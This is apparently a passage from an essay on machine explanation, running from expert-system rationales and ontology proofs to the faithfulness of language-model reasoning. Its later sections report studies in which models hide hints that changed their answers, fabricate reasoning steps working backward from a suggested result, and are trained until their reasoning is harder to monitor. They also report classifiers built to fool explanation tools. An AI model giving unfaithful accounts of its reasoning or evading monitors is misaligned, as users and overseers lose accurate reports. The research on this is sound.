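Clancey noticed that a satisfying explanation often becomes more general instead of more detailed. One rule links a low white blood cell count to *E. coli* and two other bacteria. To explain it, he goes from the low count to a weakened immune system, then to a patient with poor defences, then to infection by organisms that normally live in the body, and finally to the three bacteria. The reader already has some idea of infection as an attack on the body, and the explanation connects the rule to that idea. He wrote a program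 that produced explanations like this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

A familiar idea can also be wrong. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because bacteria "eat" glucose. Clancey says that research had discredited this account, although it was still a useful memory aid. By the four tests, the account is intelligible but not grounded. In his *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he wrote that in the 1970s his group had thought of such explanations as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now called them "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it right.

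### A program that kept its reasons

William Swartout tried to record the reasons before they were lost. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is hard to prescribe because an effective dose is close to a toxic one.

The old version explained itself by translating its code into English. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) gives an example of the output. If the patient has too much calcium in the blood, the program sets "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 and adds hypercalcemia to "the reasons of reduction". The output includes the second step, which is bookkeeping a doctor would do without thinking, but not the reason calcium matters.

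Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer knew why calcium mattered, but the code worked without that knowledge. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, therefore has a second program write the advisor and keep a record of how it did so. The program starts from two bodies of knowledge. The domain model contains causal facts, for example that high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each make irregular heartbeats more likely. The domain principles contain methods. The one for anticipating a drug's side effects has three parts:

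1. **Goal.** Anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
2. **Rationale.** Some finding in the patient and a high level of the drug both contribute to a dangerous change.
3. **Method.** If the patient has the finding, reduce the dose. Otherwise, maintain it.

XPLAIN searches the domain model for everything that fits the rationale. It finds high calcium and low potassium, writes a check for each into the advisor, and saves the causal chain that led to the check. When the advisor asks for the potassium level and the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN answers that low potassium and digitalis both increase the heart's tendency to take its rhythm from the wrong place, which can lead to a fatal disturbance, so the advisor reduces the dose. If the doctor then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that notes the similarity to potassium.

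The advisor contains the calcium check only because XPLAIN found the causal chain, so the chain is a faithful explanation of the check and an improvement on a reason added afterwards. However, the explanation is no better grounded than the domain model. A false causal link would produce a bad check and a convincing medical reason for it. XPLAIN also prompts the developer for any numerical weights the advisor needs, so a doctor can learn why calcium lowers the dose but not why it should lower it by a particular amount.

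### Which axioms, and how they fit together

Ontologies written in the web ontology language OWL can contain hundreds of thousands of axioms, and any few of them may together imply something unexpected. An older version of SNOMED CT, a large medical terminology, implied that every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand. Koopmann uses this case in *Explaining Reasoning Results for Description Logic Ontologies* to show why engineers need help, since they had to find the faulty axioms among about 300,000.

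In description logics, the logics behind OWL, a justification is a set of axioms that entails a conclusion but would no longer entail it if any axiom were removed. (In Doyle's truth maintenance system, the same word meant a record of a single inference.) A program can find a justification by removing axioms one at a time and putting back any that the conclusion needs. Practical tools remove them in large groups to save time.

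Koopmann's running example is about a university. In English, one of its justifications reads:

1. Course 214 is about botany.
2. Botany is a lecture topic.
3. Anything with a lecture topic is a lecture.
4. Lectures take place only at on-campus or off-campus locations.
5. Course 214 takes place in the Ernst garden.
6. The Ernst garden is a botanical garden.
7. Botanical gardens are not on-campus locations.

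Together these axioms entail that the Ernst garden is an off-campus location. The justification shows which axioms are responsible, but the reader has to work out how they lead to the conclusion. A proof adds the steps in between. Axioms 1 to 3 imply that course 214 is a lecture. With axioms 4 and 5, it follows that the garden is either on or off campus. Axioms 6 and 7 imply that it is not on campus, so it must be off campus.

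The proof also shows that the garden counts as an off-campus location only because someone lectures there. Without the course, the axioms would imply that the garden is not an on-campus location, but not that it is an off-campus one. Nobody would cite the lecture to explain where the garden is. The proof is correct and complete, and it helps an engineer by exposing a missing axiom, but it doesn't explain the garden's location to a visitor.

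Koopmann points out that one conclusion can have exponentially many justifications. There are usually even more proofs, so a tool has to choose one. Finding the proof with the fewest steps is hard in theory, but it usually causes no noticeable delay in practice because proofs from a large collection of real ontologies rarely had more than 20 steps.

### Which proofs do people understand?

Even a short justification can be hard to understand. A well-known example from Matthew Horridge and colleagues runs roughly as follows. No person is a film. Every R-rated thing is a film. A thing is R-rated exactly when it has a thriller script or when all its levels of violence are high. Only films have levels of violence. Together, these statements imply that there are no people.

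Most readers need the missing step, that everything is a film. Anything with a level of violence is a film by the last axiom. Anything without one has no level that isn't high, so "all its levels are high" is true of it, which makes it R-rated and therefore a film. Since everything is a film and no person is, there can't be any people.

In 2011, Horridge and colleagues published a model that predicts from a justification's form how hard it is to understand. The model adds points for features such as many different kinds of axiom, or a term that implicitly covers everything, as "film" does here. To test it, they asked a little over a dozen master's students who had taken a course on OWL whether sets of axioms entailed particular statements. The students tended to make more mistakes where the model predicted difficulty, although the fit was imperfect. Because the students were few and all from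 one class, the study is better evidence that form predicts difficulty than that the model's exact scores are right.

Other researchers have compared ways of displaying a proof. Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) took four surprising conclusions from the literature, including the amputated finger, and wrote a long and a short proof of each by hand, both in text and in formal notation. Each participant saw all four kinds of proof. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt, Knieriemen and colleagues (2021), in *In the Hand of the Beholder*, compared proofs drawn as trees with proofs written as text, and included an interactive version of each format.

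In the most informative study, *In the Head of the Beholder*, Alrabbaa, Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2022) expected different groups of users to understand different proof displays better, but found no evidence of this. When participants compared the displays directly, most preferred short, tree-shaped proofs, but this preference had no measured effect on how well they understood the proofs. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, but it does mean that designers can't rely on users' preferences to determine which proof explains best.

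That is a problem for studies that only ask for opinions. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022), ten people who often work with description logics generated pairs of proofs and said which was easier to understand. In one comparison they preferred a proof optimised for size to the standard one, and in another they preferred the more detailed proof. The paper's explanation is that the preferred proofs had simpler steps. This is plausible and would explain why neither shorter nor more detailed proofs are always better, but the study didn't test whether the participants understood the proofs. The participants were also experts, unlike most patients or loan applicants affected by a decision.

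*The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) measures the proofs themselves, including their number of steps, their depth, and how many axioms an engineer must keep in mind while reading from top to bottom. It also scores how "bushy" a proof is, from 1 for a straight line to 6.2 for a full binary tree with five levels. These measures could help a tool choose between proofs if someone shows that they predict what readers get wrong. In *QED in Context*, Shi, Torczon and colleagues watched 30 people do their everyday work in the proof assistants Rocq and Lean, and note that even experts find these tools challenging to use effectively.

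### A proof of 200 terabytes

Some proofs are far too large to display. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that we cannot colour every positive whole number red or blue without making some triple all one colour. It is possible to avoid such a triple for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

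They turned each triple into two conditions: its numbers are not all red, and they are not all blue. They then split the problem into about a million cases, and a supercomputer ruled out every one in about two days. A separate program checked the resulting proof, which takes up about 200 terabytes. A person reading one page of 2,000 characters a minute would need about 190,000 years to finish it.

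We can explain a small part of the result. Suppose someone has coloured the numbers up to 7,824 successfully, with 625 and 7,800 red, and 5,180 and 5,865 blue. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can't be red or blue without completing a triple of one colour. The theorem implies that every successful colouring up to 7,824 has a red pair and a blue pair that each form a triple with 7,825. Nobody knows a short reason why, and the 200-terabyte proof doesn't give one, because it only eliminates the alternatives.

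The proof can be checked and its premises are simple arithmetic, so it is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But in a logic like XΛ, such a proof would also belong to *Ex(S)*, the collection of explanations for the statement. A definition of "explanation" that includes this proof does not depend on whether a reader can understand it.

### MORTAL or G0037?

Another weakness of the readable systems is that they depend on well-chosen words. Swartout points out that when a program translates its code into English, the names in the explanation are basically the programmer's variable names. A user who doesn't understand those names won't understand the explanation.

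In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked his colleagues' habit of choosing flattering names, in an essay called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, he complained, has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. He recommended replacing such names with meaningless ones like G0034 and seeing whether one still admired the program. Here is what his test does to the proof that Socrates is mortal:

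```
G0031  :  Collection
G0032  :  G0031
G0035  :  G0031 → Collection
G0037  :  G0031 → Collection
G0040  :  (G0035 G0032)
G0041  :  [x:G0031] (G0035 x) → (G0037 x)

(G0041 G0032 G0040)  :  (G0037 G0032)
```

The checker accepts the renamed proof just as it accepted the original. G0037 used to be *Mortal*, but the theory doesn't record that, and the same lines could mean that copper is a metal and therefore conducts electricity. Anything a reader of the original understood about death came from what they already knew.

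Adding more axioms rules out many wrong readings. If the theory also says that whatever is G0037 one day stops breathing and never starts again, copper no longer fits. Patrick Hayes proposed in 1978 to formalise everyday physics in this style, with what Ontolog Forum describes as an "axiomatically dense" knowledge base. But the new axioms use new symbols, such as one for breathing, and McDermott can rename those too.

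A better reply is that names let people catch bad axioms that the checker can't, even though they make no difference to the checker itself. The reader already knows what "mortal" means. Giving a symbol that name amounts to claiming that it behaves like the word, and the reader can test this claim against the conclusions. Any surgeon who reads that amputating a finger is a kind of amputating a hand knows that an axiom is wrong, as does anyone who reads that everything is a film. If the ontology used codes like G0412 and G0977 instead, either error could stay there for years.

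McDermott's warning still applies, because a reader may also see more in a name than the axioms contain. In Swartout's informal trials in 1979, the advisor prompted a user to say whether the patient's renal function was stable. The user hesitated, because the patient's kidneys were working abnormally but had not been changing. Swartout, who was sitting there, said that this counted as stable. XPLAIN could not have answered the user's question, and Swartout says that it doesn't address questions of this type.

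### Turning a proof into a story

At the closing symposium in 2019, Baclawski claimed that people who aim to explain can develop complete and rigorous proofs "that can also be readable narratives", according to Ontolog Forum's chat log. He had begun to explore Rhetorical Structure Theory as a way to turn proofs into narratives.

William Mann and Sandra Thompson developed Rhetorical Structure Theory in the 1980s to describe how the parts of a text relate to one another. Usually one part is central and another supports it. The theory names the kinds of support. Evidence, for example, is meant to make the reader believe the central claim, and background is meant to help the reader understand it.

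The proof about Socrates fits this scheme well. The type of the term, *(Mortal Socrates)*, is the central claim, *Socrates_is_man* is the evidence, and *man_is_mortal* is the general rule that connects them. A program with a template for each axiom could print "Socrates is mortal, because he is a man and all men are mortal". MYCIN's templates did something similar in the 1970s, so Baclawski's claim is plausible for short proofs.

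Applying rhetorical structure theory to longer proofs requires information that the explanation term doesn't contain. Mann and Thompson define the theory's relations by their intended effect on a reader, and an explanation term doesn't specify a reader. The bank's auditor and Ann need different accounts of the same refusal, so a person or a program has to decide what to include for each of them.

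Constructing the proof as an explanation doesn't make it readable either, because the type checker has no preference for clear proofs. It also accepts this one:

```
(([y:(Man Socrates)] (man_is_mortal Socrates y)) Socrates_is_man)
```

This takes a detour through a function that is used once. An author could add a thousand more such detours, and reduction would remove them all. But reduction also removes useful detours. A proof that establishes that everything is a film and then uses this fact in ten places has the same form as the detour above, and reducing it can copy the whole argument into all ten places. The shortest proof for the reader often uses a lemma, an intermediate result worth remembering, and the type rules don't identify which results are worth remembering.

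A more realistic aim is a short narrative in which each sentence is linked to the part of the proof that supports it, so that readers could inspect the proof behind any sentence they doubt. Existing tools do some of this. *Evonne* (2022), an interactive viewer for description-logic proofs, lets users hide the proof under any axiom and select terms they already know. XPLAIN kept track of what it had told the doctor and shortened the next answer accordingly. Omitting steps does not make the explanation less rigorous as long as the reader can still check the complete proof.

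No published study appears to have tested narratives made from XΛ proofs. A good experiment would put one false axiom into the theory, give readers the narrative, and count how many of them find the error. Asking readers whether they liked the narrative would not be enough, because people's favourite displays didn't help them understand.

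## Are the reasons that statistical models give the ones they acted on?

If the bank used a language model to decide on Ann's loan, the model could refuse the loan and print a clear paragraph about her debts. It would reach that decision through billions of arithmetic operations, and nothing forces the paragraph to describe them. By contrast, a reader of a narrative made from an XΛ proof can inspect the proof.

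To get a reason from a statistical model, people can score how much each input mattered, read the model's written reasoning if it is a language model, or try to reconstruct its internal computation.

### Scores for each input

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, explains a single decision by imitating the model in the neighbourhood of that decision. For Ann it would work like this:

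1. Make a few thousand altered copies of her application, with other debts, incomes and so on.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like her real application.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum of the inputs to the results.

The weights in the sum are the explanation. Like the small decision tree from Grosof's talk, the sum only approximates the model. The weights also depend on how much the copies are allowed to differ from Ann, and there is no rule for choosing that limit.

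SHAP, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, followed in 2017. It uses a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. SHAP starts with an applicant whose inputs are all unknown, reveals them one at a time, and records how the model's expected output changes. Each input's score is the average change from revealing it, over all possible orders.

Suppose the bank's network has learned to refuse anyone whose debts are over the limit or who missed a payment last year. Half of all applicants are over the limit, half missed a payment, and the two are independent, so the network refuses 75% of them. Ann is over the limit but has never missed a payment:

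```
debts first:      75%  →  100%  →  100%     debts +25,  payments   0
payments first:   75%  →   50%  →  100%     debts +50,  payments −25

average:          debts +37.5,  payments −12.5
```

The scores add up to exactly 25, the difference between 75% and Ann's 100%. The −12.5 compares Ann with other applicants and doesn't describe what happened in her case. A reader could easily take it to mean that her good record counted in her favour, but the network would have refused her whatever her record was, and a program that tested debts first would never have checked it.

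Exact scores also take a lot of computation. Thirty inputs can be revealed or hidden in more than a billion combinations, so practical tools sample these combinations or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

LIME and common versions of SHAP run the model on invented applicants, some of them impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built classifiers (models that sort cases into categories) that could usually tell invented cases from real ones. One classifier used race to decide real cases and an irrelevant input to decide invented ones. The scores often attributed its decisions to the irrelevant input, because the tools had mostly tested it on invented cases.

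In *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), a review of 273 studies, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano complain that highlighting inputs gives "only shallow insights". They look for something better in explanations made of symbols, such as rules and logical statements, but find few studies that tested them on people.

### Which inputs guarantee the result?

One can also ask which of Ann's details were enough, by themselves, to ensure the refusal. A set of inputs *S* is sufficient for a model *M* and an applicant *a* if

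```
for every possible applicant x:
    if x agrees with a on all the inputs in S, then M(x) = M(a)
```

A sufficient set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any input is removed. In the example, Ann's only minimal set contains just her debts. Her payment record isn't in it, although SHAP gave it a score.

To find such a set, a program translates the model into logical constraints. It then uses a solver, a kind of theorem prover, to search for an applicant who matches Ann on every input in *S* but gets a different result. If the solver proves that there is none, *S* is sufficient. To reach a minimal set, the program drops inputs just as ontology tools drop axioms to find a justification.

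A sufficient set is a group of an applicant's features that guarantees the model's result, whatever the applicant's other features are. Proving that guarantee covers every possible applicant, so the trick of making a model behave differently on invented cases fails. If changing only an applicant's race would change the result, every sufficient set must include race.

The method is fast for decision trees but hard to scale to large neural networks. For the most common kinds of neural network, answering even one of the solver's questions is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. In 2019, Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva tried the approach on networks with a single hidden layer of at most 20 units. Later tools handle larger networks, often by proving the guarantee only for small changes to the input. A language model has billions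 of adjustable numbers, and Stan and colleagues still list scalable formal reasoning with such large general-purpose models as an open problem.

These proofs also cover only the network's inputs and outputs. If Ann had missed a payment as well, there would be two minimal sets, one with her debts and one with her payment record. Both would be correct, and neither would show which test the network had used.

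### Hints that go unmentioned

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model computes each word from the words before it, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the answer may also depend on things the reasoning leaves out, and it may not depend on the reasoning at all.

Researchers test for omissions by adding something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. In one such test, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the sample questions so that the correct option followed a pattern. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that such features systematically changed the models' answers and that the written explanations never mentioned them.

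In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues measured how often models' written reasoning mentions a hint that changed their answer. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a setting that rewarded using hints, the models used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

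Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of the six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer for a given question. In one hint, for example, a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model had answered B without the hint and C with it, Young counted it as influenced. By this measure, models were influenced in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint.

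A program then had to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Young used two methods. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, a program looked for telltale words such as "professor" and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. The visual hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, isn't included here because it produced few cases:

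| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

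The expert's opinion is the hint that models mention most reliably according to the keyword search, but one of those they most often leave out according to the judge. This is probably because a model can write "the professor favours C, but let me work it out" and then arrive at C. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement, while a judge looking for reliance on the hint may not.

Overall, the first method gives a rate of 69.7% and the second 82.6%. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports that keywords alone give 74.4% on the same cases. Rates vary more between models than between methods. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, they range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explains almost none of this variation.

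DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge was more lenient. Summaries of the earlier work also vary, with *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) giving the earlier result as 1–20%. A figure like 39% therefore applies to one model, one set of hints and one judge, and should not be quoted as the honesty rate of language models.

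Young's definition of influence also has a weakness, because it may count a hint as influential when the hint played no part. A small change in wording can alter a model's answer, and the new answer will sometimes match the hint by chance. Reasoning that leaves out the hint would be faithful in those cases, so some of the measured omissions may not be real.

If a customer like Ann sees only the final answer, the reason she gets will often leave out what decided it. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of the influenced cases, but the final answer did so in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, though a short answer leaves out most things.

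Multiple-choice questions with planted hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the problem in ordinary questions. For example, a model may give the same answer to two questions that contradict each other, changing its argument to justify each answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on this test but were still not entirely faithful.

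### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A chain of thought could mention every influence and still be decoration. Tamera Lanham and colleagues devised four tests for this in 2023, which *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes:

- **Early answering.** Ask for the answer before the reasoning is complete. If it is the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.
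- **Added mistakes.** Put an error into one of the steps. If the answer depends on that step, it should change.
- **Paraphrase.** Reword the steps. If only their meaning matters, the answer should stay the same.
- **Filler.** Replace the steps with meaningless symbols. If the answer survives, their content was unnecessary.

The results varied with the task. They are also hard to interpret, because a model that reaches the right answer despite an inserted mistake may have either ignored the faulty step or corrected it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports a more general objection by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally.

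*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes recent work that damaged individual steps in a model's chain of reasoning and measured how strongly the model still favoured its answer. The damage stopped having any effect between 70% and 85% of the way through the chain. Even that isn't clear proof that the later steps were just for show, because the last few sentences of many ordinary arguments only sum up what has already been settled.

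### How a model adds 36 and 59

Looking inside the model avoids some of these problems. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Units in a neural network usually serve many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates parts of the original with 30 million "features". A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can name, such as Texas or "ends in 9".

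For a given prompt, they computed how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output. The result is an attribution graph, a network of features joined by arrows. They removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

When the model adds 36 and 59, the graph shows two paths side by side:

```
rough path:     about 36 + about 60         →  the sum is near 92
exact path:     ends in 6 + ends in 9       →  the sum ends in 5

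both together:  near 92 and ends in 5       →  95
```

The researchers then asked the model how it got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. The researchers also computed the graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same two paths and no carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues say the mismatch arises because the model learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add through a separate process of adjustment during training. The school method proves that 36 + 59 = 95 from true premises, in steps that a child can follow and anyone can check. Its only fault as an explanation is that it is not faithful, because it doesn't describe how the model got the answer.

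The model gave that explanation after its answer. Another example involves a chain of thought, which comes before the answer. The researchers asked the model to calculate the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and added that someone had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backward from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written calculation changed to match.

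The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. A reader who checked the step to one decimal place would have found it correct.

For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph contained the intermediate step the model had written down, the square root of 64. A different suggestion from the user didn't change the result. The same model can therefore produce faithful and unfaithful reasoning in the same style, and a reader can't tell them apart from the text alone.

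### How far to trust the reconstruction

An attribution graph is itself a model of the original model, but it differs from LIME's weighted sum because researchers can test it by changing features inside the original. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the original model output "Sacramento".

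A similar experiment supports the addition result. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active when the model predicts the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

But the method provided satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the examples they published are successes. It doesn't explain the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, so it can't show why the model used the suggested answer at all. The graph may also contain indirect effects that don't exist in the original model. A bank couldn't use the method for every applicant, because understanding a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human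 work, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

An answer may also have no single reason behind it. In the Dallas example, the graph has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin as well as the path through Texas, so the explanation "It worked out the state first" is true but incomplete.

### The case for the models

In *Explaining Explaining* (2024), Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues hold that generative AI techniques "are, and will remain, unexplainable". They demonstrate an alternative with a team of simulated robots that looks for a man's lost keys. The robots reason in a language based on an ontology, and on-screen panels show their interpretations, plans and decisions. The panels don't explain how the robots move, because machine learning controls that. The demonstration is attractive, but "will remain" is a prediction, and the tracing of 36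 + 59 already counts against it.

Written reasoning also deserves more trust than the hint experiments suggest. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word. If a problem needs a longer series of dependent steps, the model has to write intermediate results into its text and read them back, so the text is then part of the computation. Young's hints don't require this, because a model can copy option C from the hint without mentioning it. In 2025 Sydney Von Arx, Amy Deng and colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tested hints that were hard to decode, and the written reasoning almost always showed the decoding.

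Written reasoning may also be useful without being completely faithful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, although some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. They warn that the opportunity to monitor models this way may be fragile, and later evidence supports the warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released that September, is harder to monitor than that of the preceding model. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expects the trend to continue. It found that models with better initial training can do more without written reasoning, and that later training can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

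Developers may be able to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe extra training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. It made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning others had deliberately made harder to monitor. But an informative chain isn't necessarily faithful, because a justification written for an answer that is already settled can predict that answer very well. Bakker and Anwar also report that the final answer came to depend more on the reasoning, which is better evidence of faithfulness.

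The best argument for language models is the range of questions they can answer. Ann might ask whether the bank's letter was needlessly rude, or whether she should tell her parents about the refusal. Nobody has axioms for these questions, so a system that accepts only proofs can't answer them, but a language model can give her reasons to weigh. Young notes that translating a problem into program code and running it can make reasoning faithful by construction, but that this doesn't extend to open-ended questions. Unlike XPLAIN, a language model can also answer a follow-up in the user's own terms, such as whether abnormal but unchanging kidneys count as "stable".

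A statistical model can write about a wide range of subjects, but it can also keep writing when it has no facts. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using an invented name and leaving out the usual chat formatting. The model continued with "pickleball". In a normal conversation it declined to answer, but when the researchers activated features that mark a name as familiar, it claimed that he plays chess. Whether the model answers therefore depends partly on how familiar the name is, and familiarity is not evidence of which sport a person plays.

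### A comparison on the four tests

The table compares a system such as XΛ, which accepts a claim only if it has a checked proof, with a language model that writes out its reasoning.

| Test | Proof-carrying system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | **Yes.** A short program can verify every step of the proof about Socrates, and a separate program checked the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. | **In part.** Anyone can check the sum with the carried 1, but no program can verify ordinary prose step by step. |
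| Faithful | **Yes, if the system checks the proof before it accepts the claim.** A proof written later for a loan officer's hunch fails. | **Sometimes.** Young found that 39.7% to 89.9% of influenced answers acknowledged the hint, depending on the model, and the judge affects the figure. Lindsey and colleagues found no carrying when the model added 36 and 59. |
| Grounded | **Not by itself.** The checker accepts the axiom *a18*, which explains every statement, and a credit report about the wrong woman. | **Not by itself.** Claude 3.5 Haiku supplied a sport for an invented name. |
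| Intelligible | **Only for some proofs and readers.** Students who had taken a course on OWL made mistakes with short sets of axioms, and nobody can read 200 terabytes. | **Usually easy to read, but possibly misleading.** The invented step about the cosine looks like a real calculation, and final answers often leave out a hint that the reasoning mentions. |

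## Can a proof checker vouch for a language model's reasoning?

Many researchers combine a language model with a proof checker to get the model's range and the checker's rigour. The language model translates a text into formal statements, a prover or checker tests whether a conclusion follows from them, and the model translates the result back into ordinary language. The first step is called formalization, or autoformalization when a program does it.

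A proof checker can show that the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises, but not that the premises or the conclusion mean the same as the original text.

### A refund for a broken lamp

Suppose a shop's website says: "We refund items returned within 30 days. We do not refund sale items unless they are faulty." The shop intends the 30-day limit to cover every item. A good translation is then:

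```
1.  days(x) ≤ 30  and  (faulty(x) or not sale(x))  →  refund(x)
2.  sale(x)  and  not faulty(x)                    →  not refund(x)
```

Leo bought a lamp in the sale ten days ago, and it doesn't work. The system adds *days(lamp) = 10*, *sale(lamp)* and *faulty(lamp)*, and a prover derives *refund(lamp)* from rule 1. The language model turns this proof into "You can have a refund, because you are within 30 days and the lamp is faulty."

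Now suppose Leo waits until day 45. Rule 1 no longer applies, and rule 2 doesn't apply either, because the lamp is faulty. The prover can derive neither *refund(lamp)* nor *not refund(lamp)*. To make the shop's chatbot answer "no", someone has to add the closed-world assumption that the shop gives no refunds beyond those in the policy.

A language model might instead translate the second sentence as a promise, which gives Leo a proof on day 45:

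```
2a.  sale(x)  and  faulty(x)  →  refund(x)    (from the policy)
     sale(lamp)                               (from the receipt)
     faulty(lamp)                             (from Leo)
     refund(lamp)                             (from the three lines above)
```

The proof is valid, so a checker accepts it. The chatbot then tells Leo that it has verified his right to a refund, even though the shop never meant to promise a refund after 30 days.

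This mistake is easy to make because "not unless they are faulty" suggests to many English speakers that faulty items do get refunds, and the text doesn't state whether the time limit still applies to them. Only the shop knows what it meant, and it could catch the mistake by reading rule 2a or by testing the system on cases whose answers it knows, such as a faulty sale item on day 45.

### Letting the prover decide, or letting it check

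Two systems from 2023 made this approach popular. Logic-LM, by Liangming Pan and colleagues, used a language model to translate logic puzzles and exam questions into formulas, which a solver then answered. If the solver reported an error, the model tried to correct its formulas. On five sets of questions, Logic-LM did about 18% better on average than the same models reasoning in writing. LINC, by Theo Olausson and colleagues, translated each problem several times and took the majority answer. A fairly small model using LINC beat GPT-4's written reasoning by 10 percentage points on ProofWriter, a set of artificial logic puzzles.

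In both systems the solver produces the answer, so the proof is the actual reason for it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, recommends this design for law and medicine. Its designers "move the decision outside" the black box instead of opening it. The proof is then a faithful account of the decision from the formulas onward, but the model's reason for writing rule 2a instead of rule 1 is still hidden.

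Other systems check an answer after the model has written it. *VeriCoT* (2025) checks a chain of thought one step at a time. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, and the Z3 solver tests whether the step follows from what the system has accepted so far. If it doesn't, the system looks in the original text for premises that would support it. A step fails if it contradicts earlier steps, if the text doesn't offer sufficient premises, or if the system can't translate it. The test questions came from ProofWriter, law and biomedicine. For Leo's question, the system would have to find a premise in the policy that supports a refund on day 45, and a model that misreads "unless" can produce rule 2a as that premise.

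Such a proof isn't the model's reason for its answer, just as the proof written for the loan officer's hunch wasn't the officer's reason. But if the system releases only answers whose proofs pass the checker, the proof does explain why the system released the answer.

Some products make a weaker promise, calling an answer "grounded" if it cites a document that the system retrieved. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, distinguishes "grounded" from "guaranteed". It counts citations or written reasoning as symbolic evidence only if explicit operators, such as a solver's, execute or check them.

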